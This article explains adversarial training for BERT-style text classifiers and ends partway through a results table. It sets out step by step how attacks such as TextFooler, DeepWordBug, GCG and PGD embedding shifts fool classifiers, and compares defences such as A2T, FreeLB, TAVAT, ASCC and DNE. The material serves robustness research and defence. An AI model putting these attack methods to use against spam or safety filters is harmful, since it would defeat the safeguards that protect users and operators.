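# Adversarial training for text classifiers and how it combines with other regularisers

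## What are adversarial training and regularisation of a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, or spam and legitimate emails. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the same answer when a text contains small changes meant to fool it. During training, an algorithm alters the training texts to increase the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered texts, usually alongside the originals. Regularisation is a much wider family of techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Their usual purpose is to improve accuracy on new data, but researchers have found that some also seem to make a classifier harder to fool.

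### From language model to classifier

Most experiments in this field start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or its close variants RoBERTa and DeBERTa. These models are small by current standards and take little compute to run, which Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, give as a reason industry still uses them widely for classification. BERT is pretrained, meaning it has already learned to guess missing words in passages from books and the English Wikipedia. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, showed that one extra layer is then enough to turn it into a good classifier.

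The text first becomes a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, with a special marker in front. Each token has an embedding, a learned list of numbers (768 in the standard version). The model adds two more lists to the embedding, one for the token's position and one for the segment of text it belongs to. Twelve layers then mix the lists so that each depends on the whole text, and the marker's final list serves as a summary. The extra layer converts this summary into one raw score per class.

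The softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative" become probabilities of about 95% and 5%. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. In this example, the loss is about 0.05 if the review is positive and about 3.05 if it is negative, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

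Fine-tuning means adjusting the weights, the numbers inside the model, a little at a time in the direction that lowers this loss on labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues adjusted all 110 million weights in three passes over the data, and their model classified 93.5% of test items correctly on a standard set of film-review sentences. The loss never reaches zero, because no probability reaches 100%, so training keeps pushing the raw scores apart long after the model classifies every training text correctly. Several regularisers work by limiting this separation of the scores.

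### How an attack works

A text classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary text and still be very fragile. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give the example of a BERT classifier that labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but labelled "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% confidence. An adversarial example is an altered text like this one, which the classifier gets wrong even though the true label hasn't changed.

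TextFooler, the attack that found it, is the one researchers on this subject use most. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for an attacker who can see the classifier's confidence in each class but not its internal workings. The attack has two stages.

1. Rank the words. The attack deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion by itself flips the prediction, the attack adds the rise in confidence in the wrong label to the word's score. It then drops function words such as "the" from the list.
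2. Substitute. Starting with the most important word, the attack collects up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and throws out any that move the meaning of the sentence too far, as measured by a separate sentence-comparison model. If some candidate flips the prediction, the attack picks the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap that hurts the classifier's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

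On one set of short film reviews, this attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six, with an average of 166 queries to the classifier. Much of the drop depends on the ranking of the words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same number of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The classifier's predictions evidently depend on a few words, which the attack needs to find.

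The altered texts may not always keep their labels. Jin and colleagues had human judges label original and altered reviews, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, thought that earlier studies were wrong to ask judges whether two sentences were "similar", since people will say yes when only a few words differ. They instead asked judges to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, below the 4 that stands for "agree". In one of them, a "riveting" film with a "romantic ride" had become a "baffling" one with a "sappy motorbike", so a classifier that changes its label is arguably not making an error. When the team tightened the attack's limits until people agreed that the meaning was preserved, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

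Most studies of defences run TextFooler with its original, looser limits, so their figures overstate how often a classifier would fail on rewordings that a careful reader would accept. The figures are still a fair basis for comparing defences under the same attack.

Another attack, DeepWordBug (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*), misspells the most important words ("heart" becomes "herat") so that a classifier with a fixed dictionary no longer recognises them. GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, appends a short string of tokens to the unchanged text and improves that string step by step using the classifier's gradients.

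A larger model is not always harder to attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the GCG attack on fine-tuned classifiers of many sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. On film reviews, it succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million weights but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

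### Measuring robustness

Suppose that a classifier gets 90 of 100 test texts right, and that an attack then manages to flip 60 of those 90. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered texts that the classifier gets right, is 90%. Accuracy under attack is 30%, since only 30 texts survive; the ten that were wrong from the start still count as wrong. The attack success rate is 60 out of 90, or 67%. Howe and colleagues explain why it leaves out the ten: an error on those might reflect a lack of ability and not a lack of robustness. The three figures hang together:

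attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy)

so any two of them give the third. For an undefended BERT on film-review sentences, Wang and Lin report 91.54% clean accuracy, 6.59% accuracy under TextFooler and a success rate of 92.80%, which fits.

The success rate can mislead on its own. An attack that cuts a classifier's accuracy from 60% to 30% has a success rate of 50%, so that classifier looks more robust than the one above, although it gets no more of the attacked texts right and far fewer of the ordinary ones. Accuracy under attack also depends on the attack used. Against the same BERT, TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with synonyms, left accuracy at 28.08%, more than four times what TextFooler left. Many studies attack 1,000 test items or fewer, and with 1,000 items chance alone can move accuracy under attack by a percentage point or two.

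Four test sets recur in this literature. The sizes below are those that Wang and Lin and Jin and colleagues give.

| Test set | Task | Training items | Test items | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film-review sentences, positive or negative | 6,920 | 1,821 | One sentence |
| Rotten Tomatoes (also "MR") | Film-review sentences, positive or negative | 8,530 | 1,066 | 20 words |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 25,000 | 215 words |
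| AG News | News items, four topics | 120,000 | 7,600 | 43 words |

SST-2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose 11,855 sentences were taken from the Rotten Tomatoes website, according to *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019). A result that holds on both SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes is therefore weaker evidence than one that holds on both film reviews and news. A larger version of SST-2, included in the collection of language tests *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), has 67,000 training items. That is more than the number of sentences in the treebank, so it must include labelled phrases as well. AG News is the only one of these datasets that isn't about films. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) says it contains equal numbers of items from the four largest categories of a news archive (world, sports, business, and science and technology).

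An attacker has more words to choose from in a longer text. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, a far smaller share than it needed on single sentences. In a 215-word review, that is still about 13 words.

### What training minimises

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss small. If θ stands for the weights, x for a text, y for its correct label and L for the loss, the aim is to

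minimise over θ: average of L(θ, x, y)

Nothing in this formula concerns texts that are close to x but absent from the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the formula:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is an alteration and S is the set of alterations that the attacker may make. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed alteration that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep the loss small even under that alteration. This min-max objective is attractive because a small loss on the worst allowed alteration of a text guarantees that no allowed alteration of that text will make the classifier mislabel it.

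Mądry and colleagues were working on images, where δ is a slight change in pixel brightness and an algorithm can follow the gradient towards a damaging one. Text has no such gradient because nothing lies halfway between "perfect" and "spotless", so an attacker has to choose among separate texts. Yoo and Qi (2021) calculate in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that a text of N words with M possible substitutes for each has (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions. For twenty words with ten synonyms each, that is more than 10^20.

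There are two ways around this. Text-space training searches part of the set of alterations with an attack much like TextFooler and trains on the altered texts it finds. Embedding-space training instead applies small continuous shifts to the word vectors inside the model, although the shifted vectors may not correspond to any text. Both methods only approximate the inner maximum, so the guarantee no longer holds, and a model with a low loss on the alterations the search tried can still have a high loss on the ones it missed.

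In practice most trainers also want to keep the ordinary texts in view. Yoo and Qi minimise the average of

L(θ, x, y) + α · L(θ, x′, y)

where x′ is the altered version of x and α sets how much it counts; they use α = 1.

### Regularisers with and without adversarial examples

A regulariser has the general form "loss plus penalty":

minimise over θ: average of L(θ, x, y) + λ · R

R measures something undesirable, and λ sets how heavily it counts. In weight decay, for instance, R is the sum of the squared weights, and penalising it keeps the weights small. Some regularisers don't fit this form exactly because they change the training procedure without adding an explicit term. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of the network at each step.

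Adversarial training fits the same mould. A little algebra turns Yoo and Qi's objective into

(1 + α) · L(θ, x, y) + α · [ L(θ, x′, y) − L(θ, x, y) ]

The first part is the ordinary loss, scaled up. The part in square brackets penalises the rise in loss when the text changes from x to x′. So adversarial training is itself a regulariser that penalises steepness in the loss around each training text. Other penalties also require an altered text, such as a penalty on the gap between the classifier's probabilities for x and x′.

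Example-free regularisers do not use x′. Label smoothing trains the classifier towards somewhat less than full confidence in the correct class, flooding stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level, and a raised temperature divides the raw scores by a large number before softmax. These methods add little computation because they do not search for damaging alterations, and they do not depend on assumptions about which alterations an attacker will use. However, their objectives do not include attacks, so any robustness they bring is a side effect that needs its own explanation.

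Other regularisers are usually said to help by smoothing the classifier, so that its output changes less abruptly. Adversarial training also does this, by the algebra above. If both smooth the same thing, adding label smoothing to adversarial training should help little. The gains could add up if the methods smooth different things. Adversarial training acts on how the loss changes with the text when the weights are fixed, whereas some regularisers act on how it changes with the weights when the text is fixed. The methods might even interfere with each other, because flooding keeps the loss from falling too far while adversarial training is meant to reduce it.

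Telling these cases apart requires training four classifiers: one with neither method, one with each alone, and one with both. Suppose accuracy under attack is 10% with neither, 30% with adversarial training and 25% with the regulariser. The combination should reach about 45% if the gains add, but stay near 30% if the methods are substitutes. Many comparisons leave out the classifier trained with both. Wang and Lin, for example, rank adversarial training methods and example-free regularisers on six datasets, but they test each method alone, so their ranking only shows which one to choose when using a single method.

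## How are adversarial examples made and used in training?

Adversarial training methods differ in whether the attack alters words or word vectors, and in how often the attack runs. The frequency matters because an input that fools a classifier now may no longer fool it after more training.

### Attacking the training texts once

The simplest procedure is one-off augmentation. The trainer runs an attack such as TextFooler on some of the training texts, adds the altered texts to the training set under their original labels, and trains a classifier on the enlarged set. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) used this as a baseline in *SemRoDe*. They attacked 10% of the training texts, which on Rotten Tomatoes added 850 altered sentences to about 8,500 originals.

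The weakness of this procedure is that it finds altered texts that fool the classifier before training resumes, and training then changes the weights. Let A(θ, x) be the altered text that an attack finds against weights θ. One-off augmentation lowers the loss on A(θ₀, x), where θ₀ is the set of weights at the time of the attack, whereas the min-max objective requires a low loss on A(θ, x), where θ is the current set of weights. For example, the attack might find that "spotless" fools the classifier where "perfect" did not. After a few passes over the data, the classifier labels the "spotless" sentence correctly, and the sentence becomes an easy training text like any other. The classifier may still fail on "immaculate", but the procedure doesn't rerun the attack to check. Formento and colleagues' own defence also reuses a fixed set of altered texts, which they list among its limitations.

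### A2T: attacking again before every epoch

The obvious remedy is to rerun the attack as the classifier changes, but attacks on text are slow. Yoo and Qi designed A2T ("Attacking to Training") to make repeated attacks fast enough for training. Its training loop runs as follows.

1. Train on the original texts for one epoch, meaning one pass over the data.
2. Shuffle the texts and attack them one after another, using the current weights, until the number of successes equals 20% of the training set or the texts run out. Skip any text on which the attack fails.
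3. Train for one epoch on all the original texts plus the successes, with equal weight on the two losses.
4. Return to step 2. Yoo and Qi went through three such rounds.

Ideally, the attack would run on each small batch of texts before every weight update. Yoo and Qi ruled this out because attacks on text need helper networks. TextFooler's sentence-comparison model takes up to 9 gigabytes of graphics memory, too much to fit alongside a classifier in training. A2T therefore makes all its altered texts before each epoch starts. They become outdated as the classifier changes, but never by more than one epoch.

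The attack itself is a cheaper relative of TextFooler. TextFooler's ranking by deletion takes about 215 runs of the classifier for a typical IMDB review. A2T scores every word with a single run forwards and backwards through the network:

I(xᵢ) = ‖∇ L(θ, x, y)‖₁, with the gradient taken with respect to eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of word i. The gradient gives, for each number in the embedding, the rate at which the loss rises as that number grows. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values. If the tokeniser has split a word into fragments, A2T averages over them. This ranking requires access to the model's internals, as *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) points out, but a trainer always has that access. A more serious drawback, according to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), is that the size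 of a gradient leaves out its direction. A large value shows that the loss is sensitive to a word, but there may be no real replacement in the direction that raises the loss.

So A2T still has to try replacements. It works down the ranking as TextFooler does, but it tries up to 20 candidates for each word instead of 50 and always inserts the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The part of speech must again match, but the other checks are stricter than TextFooler's. The new sentence must score at least 0.9 for similarity to the original (1 is the maximum), and no more than 10% of the words may change. During training, the attack stops after 200 queries on a text.

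Standard A2T takes its candidate replacements from a word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. The variant A2T-MLM hides the word and uses BERT to fill the gap. The neighbours usually keep the meaning, but they are chosen without regard to context, so the sentence may read oddly. BERT's suggestions fit the context but may reverse the meaning, since "dull" fits "a ___ film" as well as "riveting" does. If the label stays "positive" after such a swap, the classifier learns from a wrong label. Yoo and Qi think this is why A2T-MLM produces worse training data, and training with it lowered clean accuracy in all eight of their comparisons. TextAttack's *Making Vanilla Adversarial Training of NLP Models Feasible!* links to a ready-made version of the standard attack.

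A2T follows the min-max objective only loosely. Its attack stops at the first error, so it returns a text that the classifier only just misclassifies, and a different swap might have produced a much higher loss. A failed attack adds no adversarial example to the training data, even if it raised the loss a lot.

The argument for rerunning the attack is sound in principle, but there is little direct evidence for it. On Rotten Tomatoes, Formento and colleagues found that BERT was slightly more accurate under TextFooler when trained with A2T than with one-off augmentation (13.8% against 11.8%), but RoBERTa was less accurate (15.0% against 21.4%). They trained each model once and tested it on 500 texts. They also used TextFooler, the test attack, to generate the augmented texts, whereas A2T trained on its own milder alterations. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of rerunning the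 attack from the effect of its strength.

### Shifting the word vectors

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, avoided the search through words altogether. Their classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. They joined the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector s and computed a shift r:

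g = ∇ log p(y | s; θ), r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The gradient g points in the direction that raises the log-probability of the correct label fastest, and the minus sign reverses that direction. Dividing g by its length and multiplying by ε gives the shift r a length of exactly ε. If the loss were linear near s, r would be the shift of that length that raises the loss most; for a real network, r only approximates that shift. Computing r takes only one extra gradient, so the method can compute a new shift for every batch. Training then minimises the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at s + r.

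The direction of the shift matters. Miyato and colleagues also trained with random shifts of comparable size, and every adversarial version had a lower error rate on IMDB than every random one. They explain that in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a random shift hardly changes the loss.

A classifier could make this training less effective by enlarging its embeddings, without becoming any smoother. If every embedding grows tenfold and the weights in the next layer shrink to a tenth, the classifier's outputs stay the same, but a shift of length ε has a tenth of its former effect. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalising the embeddings. They subtract the average embedding and divide by the standard deviation, weighting each word by its frequency in the training texts. This keeps the embeddings at a fixed scale, so a shift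 of length ε stays the same size relative to them throughout training.

Virtual adversarial training, from the same paper, needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled text. Miyato and colleagues had 50,000 unlabelled film reviews. The method replaces the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and looks for the shift that moves the classifier's prediction furthest from its prediction on the unshifted text. The trainer then reduces that movement. With no shift, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and gives no direction. The method therefore adds a tiny random vector first and takes the gradient at that point.

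They intended both methods to help a classifier make fewer mistakes on ordinary text, not to defend it against attacks. A shifted embedding "does not map to any word", they wrote, and an attacker presumably cannot access the embedding layer.

### Several steps and a projection

A single step can miss the worst shift when the loss surface curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and measures the gradient afresh before each one. With X for the embeddings of a text and δ for the shift, each step is

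δ ← Π [ δ + α · g / ‖g‖ ], where g = ∇ L(θ, X + δ, y), taken with respect to δ

Here α is the step size, and Π is projection into the ball of radius ε. If the new shift is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε and keeps its direction; otherwise it changes nothing. The length is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the shift's entries, over all the words in the text. Despite the procedure's name, an attacker uses it to increase the loss.

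As a small example of the whole step, suppose that each embedding has two numbers (a, b) instead of 768, the review is the single word "good", and the raw score for "positive" minus the raw score for "negative" is 4a + 3b − 5. The vocabulary has four words.

| Word | Embedding | Score gap | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 1.0) | 2.0 | 88.1% |
| great | (1.6, 1.2) | 5.0 | 99.3% |
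| decent | (0.3, 1.4) | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| bad | (0.1, −0.2) | −5.2 | 0.5% |

Let the radius ε and the step size α both be 0.5, and let the search start from a random shift of (−0.05, −0.30).

1. The shifted embedding is (0.95, 0.70). The score gap there is 0.9, the probability of "positive" is 71.1%, and the loss is 0.34.
2. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.711) × (4, 3), or about (−1.16, −0.87). Its length is 1.45, and dividing by that gives the direction (−0.8, −0.6).
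3. A step of 0.5 in this direction adds (−0.40, −0.30), so the shift becomes (−0.45, −0.60). Its length is 0.75.
4. That is outside the ball. The projection multiplies the shift by 0.5 ÷ 0.75, which gives (−0.30, −0.40), with length 0.5.

The embedding is now (0.70, 0.60). Its score gap is −0.4, so the classifier labels the review negative, and the loss rises from 0.13 for the unshifted word to 0.91.

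No word in the vocabulary has the embedding (0.70, 0.60). The nearest word is "good", so rounding to it would undo the attack. The ball contains no other word, since "great" lies 0.63 from "good" and "decent" 0.81. The classifier labels both synonyms correctly, so an attacker limited to synonyms could not fool it on this review, yet PGD fooled it in one step. Training on the shifted point would correct an error that no text can trigger, and it would not directly expose the classifier to either synonym swap.

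Embedding-space training also assumes that a short shift leaves the true label unchanged. Here the shift goes a third of the way to "bad", and a reader can't check whether the label still holds because the shifted embedding doesn't correspond to any text.

### FreeLB and TAVAT

PGD with K steps runs the network forwards and backwards K times to find one shift. Each backward run can also deliver the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost, but standard PGD training makes no use of this and computes a weight gradient only at the final point. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, kept them all. FreeLB ("free large-batch") updates the weights once per batch, using

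(1/K) · Σ ∇ L(θ, X + δₜ, y), summed over t = 0, …, K − 1 and taken with respect to θ

This has the same effect as training on a batch K times as large, with K different shifts of each text. An earlier "free" method changed the weights after every step, so each shift was slightly out of date by the time it was used. FreeLB avoids this by updating the weights only after the search ends. It also keeps the same dropout pattern throughout the search, so all the steps attack the same network.

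The shifts that FreeLB trains on can be quite mild. Its sum includes the random starting shift, δ₀, but not the last and strongest shift, δ_K. For SST-2, Zhu and colleagues chose K = 2, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.6, so each weight update combines a randomly shifted copy of the text with a copy that one gradient step has moved further. The random starting shift is typically about 0.35 long, so a step of 0.1 leaves the shift well inside the ball and the projection rarely changes it. Unlike A2T and the method of Miyato and colleagues, FreeLB has no separate term for the unaltered text.

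FreeLB is still in use. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that used FreeLB for a logic task, although the developers dropped it on a larger model because of the extra passes it requires.

Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, objected to two features of this procedure. It starts from fresh random noise in every batch, although the same word may be vulnerable in a similar way from one text to the next. It also sets one limit for the whole text, regardless of which words matter. (By "virtual" in the method's full name, Token-Aware Virtual Adversarial Training, they mean only that the shifts match no text. Their method does use labels.)

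TAVAT keeps the shift δ for the whole text and adds a second shift ηᵢ for each token i. A table with one row per token in the vocabulary stores the shift that the token had at the end of the last attack on it, and the next attack starts from there. Each step then updates

ηᵢ ← nᵢ · (ηᵢ + α · gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖), where nᵢ = ‖ηᵢ‖ / maxⱼ ‖ηⱼ‖

The formula divides each token's gradient by the gradient's length, so without the factor nᵢ every token would move by the same amount. Suppose the largest token shift in a sentence has length 0.4 and the shift on "the" has length 0.1. The factor is then 1 for the token with the largest shift and 0.25 for "the", which shrinks the shift on "the". Finally, a projection keeps the token shifts as a whole within the ball.

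Li and Qiu say that this allows larger shifts for tokens with larger gradients. Strictly, the factor depends on a token's accumulated shift, including shift carried over from earlier texts, and not on its current gradient. Using the accumulated shift helps if a token is used the same way in every text. It helps less for a word like "light", which has different meanings in "a light comedy" and "filmed in poor light".

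### Staying among the synonyms

Some researchers have tried to keep the convenience of gradients while directing the shifts towards real words. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, compute a shift for each word, keep only its component along the direction of the best-aligned neighbouring word, and set all but the largest shifts in the text to zero. Only a few words then move, each towards one identifiable neighbour. However, that neighbour may not be a synonym. Miyato and colleagues found "bad" among the nearest neighbours of "good" in their baseline model's embeddings, because the two words occur in the same contexts. In the worked example, the shift already points at "bad", so Barham and Feizi's rule would leave it unchanged.

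Two other methods start from a list of synonyms and confine the search to their convex hull. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all; for three points it is a triangle. Every point in it is a weighted average of the synonyms' embeddings:

v̂ = Σ wⱼ · v(sⱼ), with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ wⱼ = 1

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) argues that the convex hull of a word's allowed substitutes is the best shape for the search region. The region should contain every allowed substitute and as little else as possible, and it should be continuous so that gradients can guide the search. A ball tends to miss some substitutes or include too much empty space. Earlier researchers used a box with sides parallel to the axes, which contains all the substitutes, but its surplus volume can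 grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

In the worked example, the hull for "good" is the triangle with corners at "good", "great" and "decent". The second coordinate is at least 1 at every corner, so the point that PGD found, (0.70, 0.60), is outside the triangle. Because the example's score is linear in the embedding, the classifier is right everywhere in the triangle, and the loss is highest at the corner "decent", where it is 0.51. A real network's score is not linear, so its worst point may well lie between words.

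Dong and colleagues' method, ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination), searches over the weights wⱼ. The optimiser adjusts unrestricted numbers, and the softmax function converts them into positive weights that sum to 1, so the search stays inside the hull without projection. With no further constraint, the search would often settle on a blend of several synonyms that matches none of them. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the entropy of the weights, −Σ wⱼ log wⱼ. The entropy is 0.69 for an equal blend of two words, 0.20 for a blend of 95% and 5%, and zero for a single word, so the penalty pushes the search towards actual substitutes. In one of the paper's tests, the penalty raised accuracy under PWWS, another synonym-swapping attack, from 61.6% to 75.7%. After the search, the trainer minimises the ordinary loss on the original text plus the KL divergence between the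 predictions for the original and the blend.

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) start from random blends instead. Their method, DNE, draws the blend weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random positive numbers that sum to 1. One setting controls how close the blends lie to individual words. A gradient search then moves each blend towards a higher loss without leaving the hull, and the model is trained on every point along the search.

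DNE also widens the hull to include the synonyms of synonyms, at less than half the expected weight. This prepares the classifier for how DNE handles new texts. DNE replaces every word with random blends of its synonyms, classifies several such versions, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones. If an attacker has already changed "good" to "decent", DNE will blend the synonyms of "decent", some of which are not on the list for "good". The averaging also protects the classifier, so DNE's results do not measure the effect of training alone.

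In other methods, each word's embedding changes independently during training. Zhou and colleagues argue that this weakens training on individual altered texts, because the embeddings of a word and its synonyms drift apart and the classifier then receives them in new positions. A blend spreads each update over all the synonyms in it, so their embeddings move together. Hull methods can also work without the classifier's gradient. *Less is More* (2023) tests a variant that shifts the blend's weights towards rarer words, on the grounds that successful attacks tend to replace common words with uncommon ones.

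### What each method assumes about the attacker

By choosing the alterations to train on, the trainer makes a guess about what an attacker will do.

| Method | What it trains on | When the attack runs | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off augmentation | Real altered texts | Once | Will use swaps like those that fooled an earlier classifier |
| A2T | Real altered texts | Before every epoch | Swaps a few words for close synonyms |
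| Miyato and colleagues | Shifts of length ε | Every batch | Nothing; it is meant as a regulariser |
| FreeLB | Shifts of length ε or less | Every batch, in several steps | Can move the vectors in any direction, but only a short way |
| TAVAT | As FreeLB, with more room for some tokens | Every batch, in several steps | Does most harm through the same tokens in text after text |
| ASCC and DNE | Blends of synonyms | Every batch | May swap every word, but only for words on a known list |

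Relying on a known list of substitutes is a strong assumption, because different attacks can use very different lists. Formento and colleagues compared the substitutes that attacks would consider for the same word. Those from the adjusted word vectors behind TextFooler and those from WordNet, the hand-built dictionary that PWWS uses, overlapped by only 1.6% on average. A hull built from one list will usually leave out most of the words on another.

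The central question for ball-based methods is whether a short shift in any direction can stand in for a real change of word. Zhu and colleagues call their embedding-space adversary "strictly stronger" than one that works with text, because it can reach points that no text can. But the limit on length can also exclude real word swaps, as in the worked example, where both real synonyms of "good" lie outside the ball. Formento and colleagues make the same objection about real embeddings. Attackers restrict their swaps by similarity of meaning rather than distance, and a swap usually shifts the embedding by much more than the 0.5 or so that is common in training. FreeLB's limit also covers the whole text, so a shift of length 0.6 spread evenly over 20 tokens moves each one by only 0.13.

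Raising the limit does not solve the problem, because longer shifts do not necessarily lead to synonyms. Formento and colleagues took a news item about Tiger Woods, ran about 30 large steps of FreeLB++ (a version of FreeLB with a larger ball), and converted each shifted embedding to the nearest token. The phrase "already lost out on the majors" became "strong lost partners love the majors". They also found that training with that many steps made the results worse.

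Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *PerturbScore*, defend using shifts as a stand-in for word swaps. They compared the two by their effect on the classifier, ignoring the distance between the points. For each altered text, they looked for the smallest ball in which PGD could move the classifier's output by about as much as the word swaps had. They found a match for most texts and discarded the rest, which made up 8% to 25% depending on the dataset, the classifier and the type of alteration. For a BERT classifier under TextFooler's swaps, a radius of 0.5 or less was enough in about 97% of the matched cases on both IMDB and AG News.

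This is compatible with what Formento and colleagues say about distance. PGD shifts the embedding in the most harmful direction available, so a short shift can do as much damage as a long move to a synonym in a fairly harmless direction. But as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the two changes are not interchangeable just because they affect the output equally. The shifted embedding and the real synonym are different points, and a classifier that has learned to handle the first may still get the second wrong.

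## How does adversarial training change a classifier's behaviour?

Adversarial training nearly always makes a classifier harder to fool with the attack used to generate the training examples. The benefit against other attacks ranges from almost none to just as large, depending mostly on how similar they are to the original attack. Accuracy on unmodified text usually changes by less than two percentage points, up or down.

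### The attack used in training and four others

In 2021, Yoo and Qi ran the most detailed early test. They used A2T to train BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets: IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes, 30,000 Yelp reviews, and SNLI, in which the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then attacked 1,000 test items from each dataset with A2T itself and with four attacks not used in training: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and PSO. BAE gets its replacements from BERT, as A2T-MLM does, and PSO takes them from HowNet, another hand-built dictionary. The table shows the percentage of attacks on BERT that succeeded before and after adversarial training.

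| Attack | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

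With RoBERTa included, the success rate of the four unfamiliar attacks fell in 30 of 32 comparisons, though often only slightly. The median fall was about 5 points, compared with 18 for A2T itself, and a one-point fall on 1,000 items could easily be chance. Seven of the nine falls of more than ten points were on IMDB. On Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler still fooled the adversarially trained BERT on nine texts in ten, even though it takes its substitutes from the same adjusted word vectors as A2T. This is probably because A2T can change only 10% of the words, or two in a twenty-word sentence, while TextFooler has no such limit.

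Some of the improvement on IMDB came from having more training texts. Yoo and Qi also trained classifiers on texts from SSMBA, a method that masks words and fills the gaps with a language model but doesn't try to fool the classifier. This cut the A2T attack's success rate against BERT on IMDB from 42.9% to 29.5%, more than two-fifths of the reduction that A2T training achieved. On Rotten Tomatoes it made no difference.

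### Old adversarial examples and fresh ones

In a separate test, Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 adversarial examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT and gave them to the BERT trained with A2T. The A2T-trained model correctly classified 94% of TextFooler's IMDB examples and 58% of its Rotten Tomatoes examples. But when TextFooler generated new examples against the A2T-trained model itself, the attack succeeded on 66% of the IMDB reviews and 91% of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences.

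Results on stored adversarial examples overstate robustness. These examples only just fooled the old classifier, so almost any retraining would correct many of them. A real attacker can also search again for examples that fool the retrained classifier.

### Text-space and embedding-space training compared

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compare the two families in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. They trained BERT in seven ways on Rotten Tomatoes and on IMDB, attacked each version with TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO, and also tested it on Yelp reviews. Each cell of the table gives the figure for training on Rotten Tomatoes first, then the figure for IMDB. BERT-Attack is another word-swapping attack that takes its candidate replacements from BERT. Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, without an adversary.

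| Training | Mean attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on Yelp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 / 63.8 | 85.3 / 93.5 | 87.1 / 91.2 |
| Text-space, A2T | 56.1 / 59.5 | 83.6 / 92.6 | 83.6 / 90.0 |
| Text-space, BERT-Attack | 56.1 / 52.6 | 84.6 / 92.6 | 80.4 / 90.0 |
| Embedding-space, PGD | 60.5 / 66.2 | 86.6 / 93.8 | 88.2 / 92.1 |
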